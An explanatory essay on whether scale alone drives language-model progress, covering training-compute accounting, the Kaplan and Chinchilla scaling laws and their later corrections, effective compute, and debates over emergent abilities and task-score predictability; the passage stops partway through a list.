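# Whether Scaling Alone Drives Capability Gains in Large Language Models

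## What it means to say that scale alone drives progress

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in a passage split into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The network computes these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and large models have billions of them. Since about 2020, many researchers have held that these models improve mainly because developers train bigger ones on more text with more computing power, and that new abilities follow without anyone building them in. The short form of this view, that scale alone drives progress, combines several claims that need different evidence.

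### Training and what it costs

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Performance is measured by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over text it has not seen. Lower is better, and a loss of 2.3 in natural-log units (nats) means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in ten. In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They often add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

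Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the estimate that most of the field still uses. Running one token forward through a network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2N operations for N parameters. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, another 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for D training tokens:

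C ≈ 6ND

The larger version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter, training takes 420 billion operations per token, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in total. *Apertus* (2025) gives a more detailed count of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about 7% higher, and estimates that such a run takes around 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, N means the active parameters.

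*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the same accounting to post-training, counting fine-tuning compute as 6N per token. Reinforcement learning takes about 10N per token, with 2N for the forward pass that generates the answers, 2N for a reference model's forward pass to evaluate them, and 6N for the update.

The formula implies that a small model can take more compute to train than a much larger one. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts its training compute at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Qwen3-1.7B, a recent model about a hundredth the size, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026) estimates its training compute at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than GPT-3's.

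### The scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier non-sparse language model but had nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2. It was notable for in-context learning. Given an instruction or a few solved examples in the prompt, it could often perform a task with no change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described this as a form of meta-learning, in which the model develops a broad set of skills during pretraining on varied text and then uses them to adapt quickly to the task in the prompt. They left open whether the model learns something new from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training.

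The essayist Gwern Branwen built a much larger argument on this result in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Branwen had expected the benefits of size to fade by around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 was well past that size and the curves had not flattened. Meta-learning had also appeared, although nobody had designed the network for it. And GPT-3 was crude, with an architecture from 2018 and training that amounted to guessing the next token of web text, so there was obvious room to go further. From this Branwen drew the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will keep emerging because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data at once.

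The proposed mechanism is that a model acquires abilities because they reduce its prediction error, or loss. Early in training it learns letter frequencies, which cuts its error from 8 bits per character to about 5. Learning spelling and word associations brings the error to around 3, and near 2 the model's sentences start to make sense. After that the gains become tiny. A model that has fully mastered "he" and "she" beats one that guesses between them by less than 0.02 bits per character. People manage about 0.7 bits, and Branwen argued that the remaining gap consists of everything hard, such as understanding cause and effect or keeping track of who in a story is dead. Memorising works for a while, but no lookup table can hold every sum on the internet, so with enough data the most compact way to predict the answers is to calculate them.

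Branwen acknowledged that the argument shows only that a low enough loss would require understanding, not that training will reach that loss. Training might need more text than exists, the network might keep absorbing surface facts forever, or the architecture might saturate. GPT-3 weakened these worries, but by less than Branwen suggested. Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second comes from a formula in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so the drop is about a quarter. The meta-learning was also somewhat less unexpected than Branwen made it sound, because Brown and colleagues had reasoned beforehand that in-context learning might improve strongly with scale, and they trained GPT-3 to test the idea.

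Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen reported that the curves still had not bent. The post also predicted that scale would bring further abilities, and Branwen's later annotations report mixed results. Resistance to adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) remains unproven. Continual learning has support in research but no practical use yet. Networks without attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to relate tokens to one another, remain distinctly inferior.

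### Three claims in one sentence

"Scale alone drives progress" can mean any of the following:

1. Returns: more compute keeps making models better.
2. Sufficiency: abilities such as in-context learning come from scale and need no special design.
3. Attribution: most of the gains so far came from scale.

Scaling can keep producing gains even if scale alone is not sufficient. Branwen ascribed roughly this position to DeepMind in 2020 and called it the weak scaling hypothesis. On that view, researchers have to invent the components of intelligence one by one, and each one improves with more compute once they have found it.

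Scale alone could be sufficient for progress even if the progress that actually occurred can't be attributed to scale alone. Branwen thought that recurrent networks, the older design that Transformers displaced, would probably have worked too, and that the Transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency. If so, no ability depended on the Transformer in principle, but most of the actual progress might still be due to it, because nobody was going to pay for the recurrent version.

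Whether scale explains past gains is a separate question from whether more scale will keep helping. Compute could explain nearly all progress so far and still stop helping next year if useful text ran out. Better methods could also account for most past gains even though every additional unit of compute still helps.

These meanings are easy to confuse. In the 2022 post, Branwen attributed deep learning's improvement "almost entirely" to "hardware and making better use of hardware", but making better use of hardware includes much of what others would call better methods.

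### Why "alone" is hard to test

A clean test would raise compute and hold everything else fixed. This is impossible under the formula C ≈ 6ND, because compute can rise only if the model, the data, or both grow. Kaplan and colleagues found that growing one without the other brings diminishing returns, and that a model eight times larger needed about five times the data to avoid a penalty, though later work put the data requirement higher. More data usually means more varied data, and the variety may account for much of the improvement. One of Branwen's own examples suggests this. In the video-game benchmarks CoinRun and Procgen, agents that practised on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually, while agents that practised on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

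Other design changes matter because they let developers use more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, point out that some changes to normalisation and learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training more stable, and that methods for splitting a model across many chips make large runs more feasible. Measuring progress in FLOP captures little or none of this benefit, even though developers would have struggled to use the compute at all without these changes.

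Compute also influences methods, so some of the progress credited to better ideas is due to more compute. Anson Ho, in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback and training for long reasoning would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, and became important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. More compute can also make a method easier to discover. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes a hypothetical world in which nobody had found the Transformer. By now, even a badly built one would outperform the older networks by so much that researchers could hardly miss it.

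### Putting methods and compute in one currency

Researchers usually compare scale with better methods by converting a method's benefit into the compute it saves. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation for improvements made after pretraining. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C and given the improvement, then estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to do equally well. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so an improvement that helps as much as a fivefold increase in training compute has a gain of 5.

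How much post-training helps depends heavily on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the post-training behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, improved instruction following as much as increasing training compute by a factor of more than 3,900, but gave no improvement on many other language benchmarks. Extra pretraining tends to help more evenly.

Gundlach and colleagues turn this single number into a function. For an old method, a new method and a fixed measure of performance, the gain f(C) is the factor for which the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If the old method needs 3 × 10^22 FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 10^22, then f is 3 at C = 3 × 10^22. Effective compute is the new run's training compute multiplied by the gain, so the 10^22 FLOP run has an effective compute of 3 × 10^22 FLOP, the amount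 the old method would have needed.

The value of f may change as C grows. Forethought gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP. If its gain is constant, it still doubles efficiency at 10^25 FLOP. If the gain is scale-dependent, it might increase efficiency a thousandfold at 10^25 FLOP. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, a constant gain shifts the line to the left without changing its slope, whereas a gain that grows with scale makes the line steeper. Many estimates of progress assume a constant gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does so in its main method but acknowledges that the slope could change instead.

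A little algebra shows where a growing gain comes from. Suppose that the loss, less the part that no amount of training can remove, falls in proportion to C^(−α) under the old method and C^(−α′) under the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the new method's compute gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents match, f is constant, but if the new method's exponent is larger, f grows without limit as compute increases. In small experiments, Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017, and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. These values make the power in the formula about 0.28, so every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The gain also depends on which old method is used for comparison. As Transformers get larger each year, their gain over the LSTM keeps rising, while their gain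 over a slightly older Transformer may stay the same.

A single figure for effective compute hides all of this, as *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges of its own use of the measure. Effective compute is also a poor measure of gains from distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one and kept 97% of its capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That figure overstates the efficiency gain because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation also does not by itself take a leading developer beyond the best model it already has.

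Scale-dependence is the most serious problem for the attribution claim. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two formulas for capability, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. The conventional formula is A × T. Doubling either one doubles capability, so each has a definite share of the credit. The deliberately extreme alternative is min(A, T) × T, in which better methods help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose A and T both start at 1 and both double, raising capability from 1 to 4. If compute doubles first, capability rises to 2, and the better methods then raise it to 4, so the two get equal credit. If methods improve first, capability stays at 1 until compute doubles, and compute appears to have produced the whole gain. The credit each receives therefore depends on which came first,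 even though the same two improvements produce the same total gain.

Under that alternative formula, progress would eventually stall if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues do not think this settles the matter, because growing run sizes may have led researchers to methods that favour large runs. If compute had been scarce for decades, they might have looked for and found methods that improve small runs.

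## Whether prediction error keeps falling as models grow

The claim that more compute keeps making models better is easiest to test on loss, because researchers can measure loss on every training run. Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, and looked for formulas linking loss to scale. They found three power laws:

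L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050

The first applies when data is plentiful and only the number of parameters N limits the model. The second applies when only the number of tokens D limits it. The third applies when the developer splits the compute C optimally between parameters and tokens. N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants that depend on the text and how it is split into tokens.

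In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and multiplying the compute by ten multiplies it by 0.89. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the line for compute stayed straight over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network had little effect by comparison. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

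These formulas can't hold forever. They give a loss of zero at unlimited scale, but nobody can predict text perfectly, because writers often have several reasonable next words to choose from. Kaplan and colleagues pointed this out. They also noticed that their recipe increased data so slowly with compute that the loss predicted from compute would eventually drop below what that much data could support. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10^24 FLOP and a loss of 1.7 nats, give or take a factor of ten in scale, and conjectured that Transformers might reach their best possible performance around that point.

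### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a single formula, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model they built to test their results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, the error that even an ideal predictor would make on this text. A/N^a is the extra error from having only N parameters, which limits how closely the network can imitate the ideal predictor. B/D^b is the extra error from training on only D tokens, in a finite number of steps. These last two terms make up the reducible loss. A and B set their sizes, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

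The formula also gives the best way to split a compute budget. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget who adds parameters has to give up tokens. At the best split, a slightly larger model would lower the parameter term by exactly as much as the lost tokens would raise the data term. Replacing D with C/6N and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

Solving this for N, and then for D, gives

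N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b))

Putting the best N back into A/N^a shows that the parameter term falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)). The data term stays in a fixed ratio to it, so the whole reducible loss falls at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the exponent ab/(a+b) is 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the reducible loss by about 30% (10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70). Halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)), and halving it again takes about 8,000 times the original amount.

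This exponent is about three times Kaplan's 0.050, but the two describe different quantities. Kaplan's applies to the whole loss, including the part that can't shrink.

### Why the two teams split compute differently

The teams also gave developers conflicting advice. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times larger on less than twice the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow by about the same factor, roughly three each for the same increase in compute. They estimated the exponent for model size in three ways. Taking the lowest loss at each level of compute across many training curves gave 0.50. Training models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets and finding the size with the lowest loss at each gave 0.49. Fitting the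 formula gave 0.46.

DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was clearly better, so using a larger share of the same compute on data improved the result.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so the learning rate was still high when they measured losses partway through. Those losses were higher than they would have been in a short run with a schedule matched to its length.

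That explained little. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then removed its suspected faults one at a time, using over 900 training runs. They started from an exponent of 0.86, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team found before adjusting for batch size.

- Counting the compute used by the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for every token, brought the exponent to 0.70. Leaving this layer out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study but by about 90% for the smallest.
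- Shortening the warmup brought it to 0.60. Kaplan's runs raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.6 billion tokens, which is longer than the best total training length for some small models. Those models needed extra data just to get through the warmup.
- Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, the fix that Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, only brought it to 0.57.
- Tuning the batch size and other optimizer settings for each model size brought it to 0.52, or 0.50 on a second dataset. These runs used a constant learning rate, so the Chinchilla result doesn't depend on careful decay.

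In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the difference between the two laws to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into vectors, because this made the trends cleaner. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can be the majority of a very small model's. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla law over Kaplan's range of model sizes and left out the embeddings, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

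The two explanations differ on how much each cause contributed, but both attribute the error to small models. Details that hardly matter at large scale distorted the trend there, so a straight line can fit the small runs closely and still have the wrong slope.

The correction also largely removes the conflict that Kaplan and colleagues predicted between their data and compute laws. If data grows as C^0.5, the loss predicted by their data law falls as C^(−0.048), almost exactly as fast as under their compute law, so the two lines meet at a much larger amount of compute.

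### What the replication changed

The Chinchilla fit also had a fault. At the compute used for Chinchilla, the fitted formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods supported the 20 that the team used. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) investigated by recovering 240 of the runs from a published chart. They read each model's size and compute from its dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour.

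They found two causes. The paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The program that searched for the best-fitting values had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. Early stopping also explains the original paper's very narrow confidence interval for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

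The refitted law is

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The table compares the two fits. The loss figures follow from putting the unrounded constants and the best split of compute into each formula.

| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Best model size grows as | C^0.46 | C^0.51 |
| Tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute | about 70 | about 20 |
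| Exponent ab/(a+b) | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | about 90 times | about 49 times |
| Reducible loss at Chinchilla's compute | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss at 10^26 FLOP | 1.79 | 1.88 |

Under the corrected fit, halving the reducible loss takes about half as much extra compute as under the original fit, which seems more favourable to scaling, but there is also less loss to remove. Increasing compute tenfold from Chinchilla's level removes about 0.07 nats under the original fit and 0.05 under the corrected one. The corrected values are probably closer to the truth, since they agree with the other two methods, but they rest on losses that Besiroglu and colleagues could recover only to within about 0.01.

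### Three things people call flattening

When people say that scaling is flattening out, they may mean any of three things, and only one of them contradicts the scaling law.

The most common apparent slowdown comes from the diminishing returns of a power law. Under the corrected fit, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by the same 34%, so the absolute reductions shrink. Three successive tenfold increases from Chinchilla's compute lower the loss by 0.053, 0.035 and 0.023 nats, and on linear axes improvement appears to be running out.

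The curve also bends, even on logarithmic axes, as the total loss approaches the irreducible loss E, because a growing share of what remains can't be removed. The reducible loss, which is the total minus E, still follows a straight line. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines the scaling law as this straight line. It also warns that the slope can differ between regimes, so the law describes a range of measurements and is not a theorem.

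The trend truly breaks when larger training runs have a higher reducible loss than the formula fitted to smaller runs predicts.

To tell these apart, researchers would subtract E from the loss and plot the remainder against compute on logarithmic axes. But they can't observe E directly. They estimate it as part of the same fit, and a small error in the estimate can make scaling appear to stall. Suppose the corrected fit is exactly right but a researcher subtracts the original E of 1.69. Increasing compute tenfold from Chinchilla's level would then appear to cut the reducible loss by 19%, when the original fit predicts 30%. The researcher would report that scaling had broken down, when E was simply higher than the original estimate.

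For a convincing test, researchers would therefore need to fix the prediction in advance from smaller runs, then train much larger models on fresh text of the same kind and measure them on the same held-out text. They would also need to tune each run properly, repeat some runs to measure the noise, and vary model size and data separately. They would have found a true departure if the losses exceeded the prediction by more than the noise and no reasonable value of the floor, E, could explain the gap. The evidence so far is weaker. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in the best loss as compute grew. Porian and colleagues also saw some, but after tuning, their results were fairly consistent with a power law plus a floor.

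The formula could also be wrong even if there is no wall. In the Chinchilla law, the benefit of extra data doesn't depend on model size. *Skaling* (2026) makes it depend on model size, as Kaplan's combined formula did. In one collection of training runs, this change cut the error on held-out runs by nearly half within the fitted range and by about two thirds when predicting larger models. On the points farthest from the fitted range, it was barely better than the Chinchilla law, and a modified version of the Chinchilla fit beat both. Lower error within the fitted range therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions far outside it.

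### What can bend the curve

The most obvious cause is running out of data. If D stays fixed while the model grows, the parameter term shrinks toward zero and the loss approaches E + B/D^b. Under the corrected fit, Gopher's predicted loss after training on 300 billion tokens is 2.00, and an infinitely large model trained on the same tokens would reach 1.95. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, but its predicted loss is 1.97, which is more than half of that improvement. A developer near this floor would gain almost nothing from extra compute, even if the law held perfectly. The formula assumes roughly one pass through the data, so it doesn't account for any gains from repeated or synthetic text.

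Another cause is reusing a model that has already had a lot of training. Developers often train small models far beyond the compute-optimal amount because they are cheap to run. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter, a thousand times Chinchilla's ratio. Continuing from such a model avoids starting again, but the new training may achieve less.

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured this in over 450 runs with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each base model on D₁ tokens of web text and then trained it on another D₂ tokens. In some experiments the second stage used code or mathematics. In others they enlarged the model, by stacking copies of its layers or widening them, and continued with web text. The best fit was

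L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

More initial training gives the second stage a better starting point, through α₁. But it also reduces the exponent on the second stage, α₂ − α₃ log D₁, so each further token helps less. When they included model size as well, the fitted values were:

| Second stage | α₁ | α₂ | α₃ | Model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More training on code | 0.048 | 0.126 | 0.001 | 0.238 |
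| Doubling the model by stacking | 0.087 | 0.119 | 0.003 | 0.173 |

With these values, the second-stage exponent for stacking is about 0.057 after a billion tokens of initial training and 0.043 after a hundred billion. The α₃ term clearly improves the predictions. In separate fits for a base model of 0.1 billion parameters, removing it raised the typical prediction error for stacking from 0.0028 to 0.0078. The individual exponents are much less certain. In those separate fits, α₁ was 0.106 for code but 0.981 for mathematics, a difference too large to interpret with much confidence.

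The fitted floors are also suspicious. For web text, the fitted E was 0.04, compared with 1.7 to 1.8 in the Chinchilla fits. An ideal predictor with a loss of 0.04 would typically give the correct next token a probability of 96%, which is hard to believe for ordinary writing. If the real floor is much higher, longer-trained models would be closer to it, and fitting a formula with a floor near zero would make this look like a shrinking exponent. Some of the measured saturation may therefore be models approaching irreducible loss.

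The comparison with training from scratch doesn't have this problem. A 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch eventually overtook models of the same size grown from smaller ones, given the same number of second-stage tokens. The formula also predicts that models grown from a lightly trained base should eventually overtake those grown from a heavily trained one. Liew and Kato didn't clearly see that. Models grown from the most heavily trained base still led those grown from the least trained, though the lead shrank from 0.008 nats after 148 billion further tokens to 0.004 after 258 billion, with noise of about 0.001. They trained their smallest models for longer relative to size, but the results were too noisy to show whether the lead reversed.

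Disappointing gains from a reused base model are therefore weak evidence about what a model trained from scratch with the same compute would achieve.

### Why loss might follow a power law at all

A simple model by Marcus Hutter, which Liew and Kato build on, helps explain how error falls. It assumes that language consists of separate facts and that a language model learns each one the first time it appears. The remaining error is the chance of meeting a fact the language model hasn't seen yet. Common facts turn up much earlier than rare ones. If their frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, the error falls as a power law too.

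This explains the shape of the curve but not its slope for any real body of text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the slope from two measurable properties of the text. The first is how quickly extra context reduces uncertainty about the next token, which falls towards its limit as n^(−γ) when the n tokens before it are known. The second is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which goes as n^(−β).

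The argument then runs as follows. In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations has a size of about 1/√P. A model can only learn to use a token n places back if the correlation at that distance, n^(−β), stands out from the noise. The longest usable context therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that range, its remaining error comes mainly from the context it can't yet use. Putting the usable length into n^(−γ) gives

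L − E ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which predict an exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, they were 0.265 and 0.94, which predict 0.141. Neither prediction involves fitting the curve of loss against data, and both agree with the curves from trained models. On TinyStories, fitting the first five points gave an exponent between 0.177 and 0.195, while fitting all twelve gave one between 0.149 and 0.175. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the exponent to drop like this once the usable context approaches the maximum length the model can read.

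The theory still depends partly on trained models, though. Nobody can count every possible context of useful length, so the team estimated γ from the losses of well-trained networks, and the central value for Wikipedia is based on only three points. Most of the tests used GPT-2-style models with 98 to 600 million parameters, which could use a few tens of tokens of context. It is unknown whether the same mechanism governs models that process 100,000 tokens at a time. The theory also explains only the data exponent, not why loss falls as parameters increase.

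If this explanation holds at scale, the text determines the slope of the data curve, and many different architectures would share that slope. Better designs within that family would lower the curve without making it steeper. Some researchers instead trace the power law to the way networks pack many features into a limited number of dimensions. Others have found power laws when training on artificial data with no explicit power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs, which suggests that the statistics of language can't fully explain them.

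### How far the measurements reach

Hoffmann and colleagues compared model sizes at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. They trained Chinchilla with 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, almost 200 times the largest of those budgets. Its results confirmed that a smaller model with more data was the better use of that budget, but a single run can't establish the shape of a curve. The runs that settled the dispute with Kaplan's team were far smaller, using up to about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Apertus used 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, but its training text and tokenizer were different, so its loss can't simply be added to Chinchilla's curve.

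Applying the formula to a run of 10^26 FLOP means extrapolating to more than 30,000 times the largest of those nine budgets. The results of extrapolating that far depend heavily on the method. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with a trillion parameters would need 26.5 trillion tokens when they extrapolate from the fixed-budget comparisons, and 94.1 trillion when they use the fitted formula. The original and corrected fits also predict incompatible losses. At 10^26 FLOP, the original fit predicts a loss of 1.79, which is below the 1.82 that the corrected fit gives as the lowest loss any model could reach on that text.

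## Whether lower prediction error brings better results on tasks

Most of the tokens that go into the average loss are irrelevant to a given task, whose score depends on a few particular tokens. If ℓ is a model's loss summed over the tokens of the correct answer, its probability of giving that answer is exp(−ℓ), and ℓ can fall much faster or slower than the average loss. Many tests also give no credit for a nearly correct answer. So the average loss can follow its power law while scores on a task stay flat, jump or get worse.

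### How all-or-nothing marking produces jumps

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, then improved sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, several model families only matched chance at 10^22 FLOP but clearly beat it at 3 to 5 × 10^23.

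Even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was at fault and suggested a different architecture. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design, using 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. This is decent evidence for the sufficiency claim, since more scale was enough to overcome a failure that experts had attributed to the architecture.

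Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a less dramatic explanation for most of the jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
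|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.89 | 5.9 | 0.01% |
| 0.64 | 0.45 | 3.6 | 1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

The loss roughly halves from each row to the next. A tester with 100 questions would probably see no correct answers in the first row and about one in the second, then watch the score climb to 60 and conclude that an ability had appeared. Counting wrong tokens instead would have shown steady improvement.

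Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, the jumps disappeared. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two marking rules, exact match and right-or-wrong multiple choice. That figure may partly reflect how common those rules are.

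Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer was improving while the scores were still flat. But they thought the lack of partial credit couldn't fully explain the jumps, because some occur on classification tasks, where no answer is partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple choice also has a threshold. The probability a model gives to the right option can rise for a long time without improving its score, until it exceeds the probability of every other option. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, the jumps they had selected disappeared.

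### Jumps that a finer metric doesn't remove

Some jumps in performance also appear on continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tracked their scores on 12 tasks as the loss fell. Scores on eight tasks improved from the start. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option, a continuous measure, showed the same threshold.

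The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it can improve without the model learning any answers. In the version Du and colleagues used, where lower is better, a model that confidently picks one of four options at random has an expected score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. The second model scores better only because it is less confident. This makes the LaMDA result less decisive than it looked.

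In these experiments, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for long enough crossed the threshold at the same loss as a large one. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this text and tokenizer.

The threshold on MMLU may also depend on how the question is asked. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that compute explained 28% of the variation in loss when models answered with a letter, but 61% when they scored the letter together with the text of the option. The best accuracy hardly changed (82.0% and 81.3%). MMLU results improved smoothly with the second format. Models may suddenly gain the skill of matching letters to options rather than the knowledge, but this is a conjecture.

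Network depth creates a different kind of threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. A shallower network can't solve it, whichever metric is used. But the problem is a constructed one, so the result doesn't establish that depth causes the jumps on ordinary benchmarks.

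### How often task scores are predictable

Researchers who forecast task scores usually go through the loss. One common formula is

error = ε − k · exp(−γL)

While the loss L is high, the error stays near ε, the level expected from guessing. As L drops, the error falls faster and faster.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often such a curve fits. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of 46 tasks from one earlier study, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy, had no trend, or jumped. All the tasks came from a single set of experiments, so the 39% isn't an estimate for tasks in general. Some of the tasks without a trend may have been too hard for the models in that study.

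They also showed that ordinary changes of setup can alter the result:

- **Text used to measure loss.** On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on a corpus called RedPajama looked better than models trained on another, C4, when both were compared at equal loss on C4. Measuring the loss on program code reversed the order.
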